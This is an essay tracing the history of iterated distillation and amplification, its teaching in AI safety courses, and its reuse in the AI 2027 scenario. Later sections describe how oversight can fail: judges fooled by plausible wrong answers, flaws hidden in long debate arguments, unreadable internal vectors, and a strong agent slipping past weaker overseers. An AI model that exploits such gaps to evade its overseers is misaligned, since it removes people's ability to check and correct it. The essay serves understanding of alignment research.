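On 27 May 2022 Gabriel Mukobi, posting as Gabe M, published *Iterated Distillation-Amplification, Gato, and Proto-AGI* on LessWrong. It was his first post there, and he described himself as somewhat new to alignment. His explanation, which he labelled "Re-Explained", was based on Cotra's summary of Christiano.

Mukobi asks readers to imagine a novelist with a deadline and an AI friend who writes terribly but is fast and doesn't mind questions. When asked for an epic fantasy, the friend produces two sentences about a girl who eats gold, flies, falls ill and dies. The novelist therefore asks for small pieces, such as a description of a mentor or the end of a scene, often several times over. The novelist keeps the best version or writes a new one, and the book turns out slightly better than it would have without the friend. The novelist can then train the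 friend on those questions and the final answers, and finishes the next book a month early. After a couple of years, the friend can write a great novel from a one-line prompt.

Mukobi kept the alternation between slow joint work and fast imitation from *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. He also kept two of Cotra's three conditions, that alignment has to be preserved in each of the two steps, and added that the first AI has to be aligned too. He dropped her third condition, that some people can keep amplifying without limit. He also left out her reason for wanting the scheme, which was the choice between fairly safe narrow training and powerful broad training.

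Mukobi's example differs most from Cotra's in where the improvement comes from. In Cotra's, H gives different jobs to different copies and combines the results. Mukobi's novelist also divides up the book, but much of the gain comes from asking the same question repeatedly and choosing among the answers. Suppose one answer in ten is good. Ten attempts will include at least one good answer with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If the friend learns perfectly from the chosen answers, it will succeed about 65 per cent of the time on its first attempt, and ten attempts in the next round will almost never all fail.

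Progress is fast at first, but it depends on the novelist recognising the best answer. Iterated amplification is for work that a person can't judge unaided, but this novelist reads and judges everything. The story's proof of success is that the books fill the bestseller lists, the kind of easily measured proxy Cotra had warned about.

Mukobi wrote that IDA had already made narrow AI more capable, but was still only theoretical as an alignment plan because nobody knew how to make either step preserve alignment. Readers could miss this distinction in the AlphaGo Zero comparison. He then applied the IDA framework to Gato, a DeepMind model announced 15 days earlier. Gato had 1.2 billion parameters and had learned more than 600 tasks, mostly by imitating specialist AIs. Mukobi reasonably called it a distiller, and suggested that making it larger would amplify it. But Christiano wanted amplification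 to produce a better overseer, and enlarging a model doesn't do that, even though it may well make the model more capable.

In the comments, someone who was taking a group through an alignment course doubted that 20 physicists given the problems of the day would have come up with relativity. Mukobi answered that 20 scientists are more likely than one to have the necessary idea, and 1,000 more likely still. Like the novelist's method, this works if somebody in the crowd can have the whole idea and the others can recognise it. Factored cognition instead requires that people who each see only a small part can assemble an idea none of them has had.

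### A week on task decomposition

The commenter's course had a week on IDA and used a curriculum that Ngo, an AI researcher, had compiled for people from a wide range of backgrounds. BlueDot Impact, which grew out of Effective Altruism Cambridge, later ran the course. In *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, Reynolds put the total work at about 30 hours over eight weeks, including a project. The readings for week 4, "Task decomposition for scalable oversight", took about 110 minutes. "Scalable oversight" means methods that let people supervise AI on tasks too complicated for one person to evaluate.

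BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* assigned OpenAI's announcement of iterated amplification and the 2018 paper. *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano's post on strong HCH and *Factored Cognition* were optional. Cotra's summary was not included. By June 2024, the *Template Session Plans* called the unit "Scalable oversight". The BlueDot Impact reading list under that title still included the paper, alongside readings on debate and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one and is supposed to surpass it. Miles's video was optional, and the two posts on HCH were no longer listed.

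| Version | Where amplification belongs | Core readings about it | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Task decomposition for scalable oversight | OpenAI's announcement and the 2018 paper, among seven readings | 110 minutes |
| Mid-2024 | Scalable oversight | The 2018 paper, among four | 100 minutes |
| Latest | "More safety techniques", in a unit on training safer models | No separate reading, among three | 25 minutes |

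Students could also listen to the paper. TYPE III AUDIO offered an early recording among the course readings, and the AI Safety Fundamentals podcast later included the paper as an episode. The paper explains the missing training signal, the loop and the toy experiments, but contains little of Christiano's case for corrigibility, so a student who did all the core reading could think of iterated amplification as a way to produce better feedback and never learn what was supposed to keep the AI helpful between rounds.

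The Paris text combines the paper's motivation with Cotra's, but gives different meanings to two names that Christiano uses for the same scheme. It uses "iterated amplification" only for a growing tree of assistants and "IDA" for training a model with the tree's help. To illustrate the tree, it describes a person who knows no theoretical physics and has 15 minutes to answer a research question about supersymmetry. Could they do it with 100 assistants who also have 15 minutes each? What if each assistant had 100 more?

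The second tree contains 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 people. At 15 minutes each, they have about 2,525 hours, or 15 months of one person's full-time work. That is less time than a physicist spends on a doctorate, even if none of it goes to coordination. A third level would bring the total to more than 120 years. Adding levels soon provides plenty of time, so the main doubt is whether people can use it in 15-minute pieces.

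*AGISF Week 4* gives evidence for and against the idea that people can divide up enormous tasks. Humanity went to the moon, which no individual could do, and this suggests that they can. But Garry Kasparov beat a large crowd of amateurs in an online chess game in 1999, even though strong players helped coordinate them. Neither case fits the question well. The moon programme employed specialists for years, while the simplified workers in the text all have the same knowledge and only a few minutes. The chess crowd voted on its moves, which tests whether many people can pool their opinions, not whether they can split a problem.

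The text also describes a modern version of the loop, which had helped some students. A person fine-tunes a powerful language model into an aligned assistant, then uses it to give better feedback and train a better assistant. This version is easy to picture, but the first assistant already has abilities that the person lacks. Christiano's induction starts from a human and increases capability in small steps, so that the overseer always stays more capable than the model being trained. In the modern version, the first step is the largest, and ordinary fine-tuning has to make it safe.

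Several results with language models serve as examples of amplification. OpenAI trained a model to summarise a book by summarising short passages, then summarising the summaries, and so on. People could judge the final summary from the chapter summaries without reading the book, which comes close to what Christiano proposed, although the method could miss the larger plot. Asking a model to reason step by step raised its score on one test from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent. On another test, GPT-3 scored 16.2 per cent with step-by-step reasoning and 99.7 per cent when prompted to list easier subproblems and solve them in order. These prompting results show that decomposition can make a model more capable, but they leave out most of the iterated amplification loop because no person oversees the pieces and no new model learns from the answers.

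### The textbook

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) put much of this material into a textbook. In *Chapter 08*, Grey and Segerie (2024) place iterated amplification after task decomposition and methods that supervise an AI's reasoning, and before debate and weak-to-strong generalisation. They describe three ways to amplify an overseer: adding more experts, providing AI assistants, and splitting up the task. They state that splitting the task isn't necessary, which agrees with Christiano's later description of a general framework.

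Grey and Segerie also cover reliability and security amplification, which the course readings mostly skip. If each model misbehaves 1 per cent of the time and any failure ruins the result, a result that combines ten decisions fails about 9.6 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰). They suggest redundant systems and majority votes to reduce this rate. They explain that security amplification aims to make harmful inputs exponentially harder to find, but leave out Christiano's method of splitting questions until the pieces are too simple to contain an attack.

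In their main example, copies of a language model collect a patient's symptoms, match them with known diseases and suggest tests, and another step combines the results into a report. Medical experts then review the report, and the model learns from their feedback. A beginner can follow this easily, but if the experts can judge the whole report, ordinary human feedback would be enough.

Distillation changes more in Grey and Segerie's account, which describes it as compressing a large "teacher" model into a smaller "student" that learns both the teacher's answers and the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible answer. This is the usual meaning in machine learning. In Christiano's scheme, the teacher is a person working with copies of a model. This team gives answers without probabilities, and the new model has to be faster than the team but needn't be smaller than the old model.

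*What is Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA)?*, a draft answer for the question-and-answer site AISafety.info, makes a more serious change. In its version, a group of human experts trains a "tier-1" agent that is better than they are, copies of that agent train a better tier-2 agent, and so on. The improvement comes from distillation, the step in which Zhu and Nguyen expected a loss. If each agent surpasses the whole group that trained it, the overseers are less capable than the agent they oversee in every round.

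The textbook lists Cotra's three conditions under "Limitations and Criticisms", along with cost and the danger that small errors accumulate. A student may therefore mistake them for objections to the scheme, although they come from a sympathetic summary of what it needs. The textbook also lists errors in the AI-generated audio version of the chapter, including the claim that amplification always means a team of AIs, and describes everything at the end of the recording as "sloppy".

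| Part of the agenda | Askell | Mukobi | Paris text | Grey and Segerie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Competitiveness | Absent | Absent | Good: asks for a low cost of safety | Weak: running costs only |
| Training on approval | Absent | Absent | Weak | Weak |
| The loop | Good: one round | Good: relies on selection | Full | Good: distillation as compression |
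| Decomposition and HCH | Good: no HCH | Weak | Full | Good |
| Corrigibility | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Informed oversight | Absent | Absent | Weak: warns of misleading explanations | Weak: supervises reasoning |
| Protection against rare failures | Absent | Absent | Absent | Good: two further kinds of amplification |
| What is unsolved | Absent | Good | Good | Good |

### The 2025 and 2026 syllabuses

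In February 2026, *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)* (Landes, 2026) listed four courses, covering AGI strategy, technical AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. BlueDot's older alignment course was not among them. The core readings on further safety techniques in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* no longer include the amplification paper, but they still include *Can we scale human feedback for complex AI tasks?*, the overview that came before the paper in the mid-2024 unit.

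Older syllabuses stay in use because BlueDot lets other groups reuse its curricula without asking permission. In autumn 2025 TAISI, an AI safety group in Toronto, ran a fellowship using an almost exact copy of BlueDot's alignment curriculum, with scalable oversight in week 4. MAIA, a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists weak-to-strong generalisation and debate, but not amplification, in its 2026 outline for the week on oversight. In a fuller description of week 5, MAIA asks students to compare those two methods with task decomposition and assigns BlueDot's overview as core reading.

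## What readers took away, and how the explanations aged

A syllabus shows what teachers assigned, but not whether students understood or used it. Most of the evidence on that comes from people who cared enough about LessWrong to comment there, and from the site's vote on its best posts of 2018.

### One researcher and 59 voters

During that vote, a reviewer wrote under *Paul's research agenda FAQ* that reading it was the first time he felt he understood the whole agenda rather than only pieces of it. He thought the FAQ was a major reason he later came to work on the agenda. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, identifies him as Evan Hubinger, who went on to lead a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment.

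This is the best evidence that any of the retellings changed what somebody did, because it connects a specific document to a specific decision. Hubinger did theoretical research with Christiano at OpenAI, but he had already interned at MIRI and worked on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper about models that pursue goals of their own. The FAQ therefore probably affected which alignment research he did more than whether he did any. Lightcone also quoted him on a page that asked donors for $1 million, and fundraising pages leave out readers who gave up on the FAQ halfway.

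Two other reviews are positive but vaguer. One called the FAQ a big public step in clarifying what Christiano was talking about. The other reviewed Yudkowsky's critique and valued both the critique and the FAQ for showing two people with deep disagreements answering each other. The sequence left out both debates, so it lacked what the second reviewer had learned most from.

According to *2018 Review*, the FAQ came seventh among the 20 AI posts in the vote and outside the top 15 of all 75 posts. Only 59 of the 430 eligible people voted, and the median post received 17 votes. The organisers estimated that moderately strong votes from two or three people could move a post by about ten places. One organiser worried that voters had ranked posts by prestige more than by truth or usefulness. He or she suggested asking in future whether people had thought about a post's ideas in the past year. Answers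 to that question would have been a better test of the FAQ's influence than its rank.

Surprisingly, nothing from *Iterated Amplification* appears on the list of leading AI posts, although both of the other sequences that the Alignment Forum launched in autumn 2018 had a post on it. *Embedded Agents* came first and Shah's essay on coherence arguments came fifth. Christiano's highest entry, in third place, is about how suddenly AI progress will speed up. Voters therefore preferred the FAQ, which Christiano had dropped from his plan for the sequence, to everything he kept. This may be partly because many of his posts were reprints that regular readers had seen years before.

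All these people were already close to the subject. The FAQ's title refers to Christiano as "Paul", and one reader complained that his surname did not appear until the acknowledgements.

### What the objections reveal

One reader of the FAQ quoted Cotra's condition that distillation must produce an agent that behaves as H would have, and concluded that even the first round requires something close to uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer. The reader saw little use for the rest of the scheme, because a trusted team of uploads running at high speed could stop dangerous AI without further rounds. The inference is reasonable if one takes Cotra's wording literally, but it fails for Christiano's scheme because the early assistants may be much less capable than a person.

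Another reader found a missing step in the scheme. Christiano wanted each model to satisfy two guarantees, that it performs well on average and that it never works against its operator. The reader supposed that the amplified system satisfies both and asked whether the model distilled from it would. If distillation introduces something harmful, the amplified system has to notice it. Neither guarantee ensures that it will, because an overseer can perform well on average and still miss an obscure problem, and a harmless overseer can still be fooled. The induction needs a third guarantee, that each overseer can detect any violation in its successor, including a failure of the successor's own ability to detect violations.

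Armstrong had illustrated the same need for informed oversight with his example of the king and his ministers, but this reader derived it by reasoning about how the loop works.

Links to the FAQ give a rough idea of how long people kept using it in discussion. GreaterWrong's copy lists 32 later posts and comments that link to it, counting some cross-posted items twice. Of these, 25 date from 2018 to 2020, none from 2021 and seven from 2022 to 2024. Three of the last seven belong to one discussion about writing more clearly, one is a Lightcone fundraiser, and one is an interview with Zhu about religion. The FAQ seems to have become an example of good explanation at about the time people stopped arguing over its contents, though people may have read it without linking to it.

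### A newcomer asks whether anyone still works on this

In 2021 a newcomer found the sequence through an FAQ on getting started in alignment research. The newcomer enjoyed the first few posts, but many were from 2018, and a March 2021 article gave the impression that Christiano had found problems with iterated amplification and moved on to imitative generalization. The newcomer asked whether anyone was still working on iterated amplification.

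Christiano still considered IDA plausible, but he found the existing versions unsatisfactory in some way. He gave two reasons for looking further. One was a limit on what a model trained this way can do, which he had described in his essay *Inaccessible Information*. The other was a limit on the size of the tree of questions, which Beth Barnes had described for debate.

Inaccessible information is information a model has but nobody can train it to report. Suppose a model learns to predict what Alice will say next. Developers can check its predictions against what she says. To predict well, the model may have to represent what she is thinking, but if developers ask it about her thoughts, they can't check its answer. Training could just as easily teach it to give answers that sound right as answers that are true.

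This threatens competitiveness as well as honesty. A system trained only on results can use everything it knows, while one trained on answers that a team of people and assistants could justify can use only what that team can extract. If important knowledge stays inaccessible, the aligned system will perform worse, which Christiano had always counted as a failure.

### An error that nobody can find

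Barnes's problem arises when an argument contains an error that neither debater can find. Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false conclusion with 100 steps, one of which is wrong. The opponent may know the conclusion is false but not which step is wrong, so each step looks 99 per cent likely to be sound. If the opponent has to pick one to attack, it will pick a sound one 99 times in 100 and lose.

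Letting the opponent win by saying that there must be an error somewhere would not solve the problem, because a dishonest opponent could then defeat any long argument, including a correct one, in the same way. In the guide, Harth accepts that debate may fail if the critic is too weak to find a flaw. Barnes's point is worse for debate, because the dishonest side can deliberately build arguments whose flaws are too hard to find.

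Christiano thought the trees in iterated amplification had a matching limit. He wrote that they could still be arbitrarily large compared with what the human overseer could do, but that the models' capability now seemed to limit their size. A tree of 88,573 consultations is of little use if the model can't do the work they represent. The change mostly affects Cotra's third condition, that some people can keep amplifying without limit, because on Christiano's later view the models must also be capable enough.

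He had discussed some of these problems before 2018, but he did not know then whether they would require a fundamentally different algorithm or only small adjustments.

### Imitative generalization

Imitative generalization is meant to let people use what a model has learned from data without working it out from first principles. Suppose developers have labelled photographs of two breeds of dog, and every husky is standing on snow. They want correct labels for new photographs, including some of huskies on grass. An ordinary model might learn to recognise snow rather than huskies.

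Instead of training a model on the labels directly, developers search for a set of notes, z, that would help a person H to predict them. They choose the z that maximises

log P_H(z) + Σ log P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, z).

The first term measures how plausible H finds the notes. The second measures how well H, using the notes, predicts each known label yᵢ from its photograph xᵢ. Notes about snow might predict these labels as well as notes about ears and coats, but H knows that breeds don't depend on the weather, so H finds the notes about ears and coats more plausible. H then uses the highest-scoring notes to label new photographs, and a fast model learns from those labels.

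For an important task, the notes could be far too long for anyone to read, so H would need something like amplification or debate to use them. This is why Christiano described the new method as "pretty contiguous with IDA". It depends on very similar assumptions, and HCH limits what it can do in basically the same way. H still has to be able to judge whether the notes are plausible, and the tree of helpers can still go wrong.

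Zhu's FAQ had come close to giving the reason for the change. In discussing translation, Zhu reported Christiano's view that people would at some point have to rely on a brute statistical regularity, that X commonly leads to Y, without breaking it down further. Notes learned from data are a natural place to put such regularities. Zhu also listed extracting information from a trained model among the most important open problems, so the FAQ prepared readers for Christiano's later work better than Cotra's summary did, though both date from 2018.

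Christiano told the newcomer that imitative generalization did not handle every case either, and that he was now focusing on the hardest ones. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, about getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. Anyone who started with that month's Filan interview rather than the sequence at least heard Christiano after his work had changed direction.

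### How he judged a method

Christiano rejected the newcomer's word "paradigm". He saw iterated amplification and imitative generalization as training strategies within one research method, in which he looked for any situation where an algorithm would fail and then tried to repair it. He kept looking for alternatives to IDA because he could describe cases it would not handle, not because an experiment had gone badly.

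He contrasted this with recursive reward modelling, where the overseer judges actions by their results. A model can therefore use intuitions people do not understand and take actions that nobody could have recognised as good beforehand. But a group of weaker agents has to keep a stronger one in check. Developers could review actions in advance and block any that are predictably dangerous, but the strong agent might still overtake slightly weaker ones with a plan that doesn't look dangerous. Christiano agreed that such failures might occur only long after AI had changed the world. He was not comfortable relying on that in his own research, and added that most people cared more about whether an algorithm works in practice.

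How well the explanations aged depends on what the reader wants from them. Readers mainly interested in practical oversight can still learn useful things from the 2018 material, because the known limits may not matter for current systems, but the later essays are necessary for anyone looking for a scheme that works at any level of capability.

The sequence does not help readers choose. Its preface still calls iterated amplification the most concrete existing framework for aligning powerful machine learning, and has no note about inaccessible information, obfuscated arguments or imitative generalization. Christiano's answer is in the comments below the preface. Another commenter thought Christiano was writing posts about his more current approach and promised to ask him how to update the sequence. Readers who follow the preface's advice to start with the third section could easily miss the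 exchange.

### From oversight to self-improvement

While Christiano was looking for better training strategies, others began to see his loop in language models. In 2022 LessWrong readers discussed a paper in which a model reasons about its inputs and then trains on its own conclusions. One reader compared this with IDA, which can start with simulated humans thinking about a problem and then train a new model on their conclusions. The comparison works to the extent that the language model is simulating a human. The same reader suggested that sceptics could now test their objections by checking whether abilities stop improving or amplified systems become misaligned.

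That was a good suggestion, because the 2018 puzzles could not reveal misalignment. But a test without people would examine only part of the scheme. If the model kept behaving well, that would be little evidence of whether a person could have detected bad behaviour.

By 2025 the name had begun to refer to self-improvement alone. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) considered what happens when developers spend more computing power on running a model instead of training it. If customers use the extra power, the first human-level models may have less impact because they will be expensive to run. If the developer uses it to help train the next model, the effects are harder to predict and range up to "a form of recursive self-improvement via iterated distillation and amplification".

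Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* and GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* also contain the same sentence about IDA. The GovAI version softens a nearby claim, saying that the trend could "potentially undermine" rules based on training compute, whereas Ord had expected it to derail them. All three are versions of one essay, so they should not count as independent uses of the term.

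The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, took its diagram of IDA from Ord and brought the name to a much larger audience. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain makes two breakthroughs in March 2027 that lead to a model called Agent-3, and one of them is IDA. Agent-3 thinks for longer, uses tools or consults other AIs, and is then trained to reach the same results quickly.

| | Christiano's scheme | *AI 2027* |
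|---|---|---|
| How amplification works | A person splits up a question and consults copies of the model | The model gets more time, more copies and tools, and an intensive process selects the best results |
| Who or what judges an answer | A person with AI assistants | A check against a known result, and later the models themselves |
| What distillation is for | Making an overseen system fast enough to compete | Making the next model more capable |
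| What has to survive each round | Alignment, corrigibility or something similar | Nothing in the description of IDA |

The company soon runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times their normal speed. But its overall algorithmic progress is only four times as fast, because other parts of the research slow it down.

The other breakthrough lets the model pass long vectors of numbers to itself instead of having to write its thoughts as text. These vectors can hold more than 1,000 times as much information as a written token (a word or part of a word), but people cannot easily read them. In the scenario, IDA starts working in the same month that informed oversight becomes much harder.

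When OpenBrain turns to alignment in April, its plan mentions weak-to-strong generalisation, red-teaming, scalable oversight and honesty tests, but not IDA. It does use the previous model, Agent-2, to help people supervise Agent-3. A person assisted by copies of the last model is close to what Christiano meant by an amplified overseer, but the scenario does not link this to IDA. The arrangement does not work very well, because Agent-2 reduces the monitors' workload without closing the gap in understanding between them and Agent-3.

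### When the judge can be fooled

The name could take on such a different meaning because the usual introductions already separated the loop from its safety argument. The scenario also uses Cotra's comparison with AlphaGo, and her pseudocode fits OpenBrain's training as well as it fits Christiano's scheme. Christiano's general framework did not have to include a human, but it still required distillation to preserve alignment or a similar property, a requirement that the later use of the name dropped.

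The choice of judge matters even to someone who cares only about capability. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers are right, 10 per cent are wrong but fool the judge, and 70 per cent are wrong and the judge detects them. The developer discards the detected errors and trains the next model on the rest. If that model learns perfectly, about 67 per cent of its answers will be right and 33 per cent will be errors that fool the judge, so both shares more than triple. Another round changes nothing, because the judge now accepts every answer.

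For mathematics and code, a program can often catch such errors. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, describes the usual method as self-distillation, in which the model generates candidate solutions, keeps those that pass a check and trains on them. Repeating this training without a new source of data can bring gains, up to a point. The method works best when checking is easy, so the survey can explain it without Christiano's problem of work that nobody can judge.

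The scenario includes this limit. Its early versions of IDA work on tasks with clear answers, and its breakthrough depends on models becoming good enough to judge more subjective work, such as the quality of a finished product. Christiano's proposal starts with the same difficulty, but he wanted to extend human judgement, whereas the scenario assumes that model judgement will become adequate.

### The complaint about sources

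In *The AI 2027 report is not backed up by evidence*, Davies argued that the scenario misrepresented its sources, and used the passage on IDA as his example. The passage opens with the claim that self-improvement for general intelligence had already seen minor successes, and links to the 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues. Davies objected that the paper's experiments covered five narrow algorithmic puzzles and that it explicitly left real-world tasks to future work. He concluded that the paper could not support a prediction about general abilities.

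A LessWrong commenter answered that the link belongs to the first sentence of the passage and was clearly not meant to justify the last one, about subjective tasks. Davies replied that even the first sentence refers to general intelligence, which the puzzles do not involve. On the EA Forum, one person guessed that the scenario was clumsily worded and meant that a better version of the paper would exist by 2027, and found a separate critique of the scenario's timelines model much more worrying. LessWrong users voted Davies's post down to –17, and one told him he lacked background knowledge expected on the site.

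Davies was right that the 2018 paper only weakly supports a sentence about general intelligence. His wider claim, that the theory had found little success beyond such narrow tasks, depends on what "the theory" means. Loops without a person in them have improved models at real mathematics and programming, but it is still unknown whether people can oversee a model by splitting up messy tasks. Neither the disputed passage nor Davies's complaint mentions that Christiano proposed the loop as a way to keep AI aligned.

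The scenario still contains the original passage. The team behind it has responded to criticism elsewhere, and one person who worked on the timelines model accepted some of the separate critique and promised changes to the write-up. In July 2025 the team moved its median forecast back by a year and a half, and in December it replaced a graph because the original curve was wrong.

The 2025 study of scaling laws for oversight and the March 2026 post addressed to "IDA skeptics" both still use the term in its older sense, for the safety proposal. Someone who searches for it now will therefore find it described both as a method of oversight and as a route to recursive self-improvement, often with the same two-step diagram.
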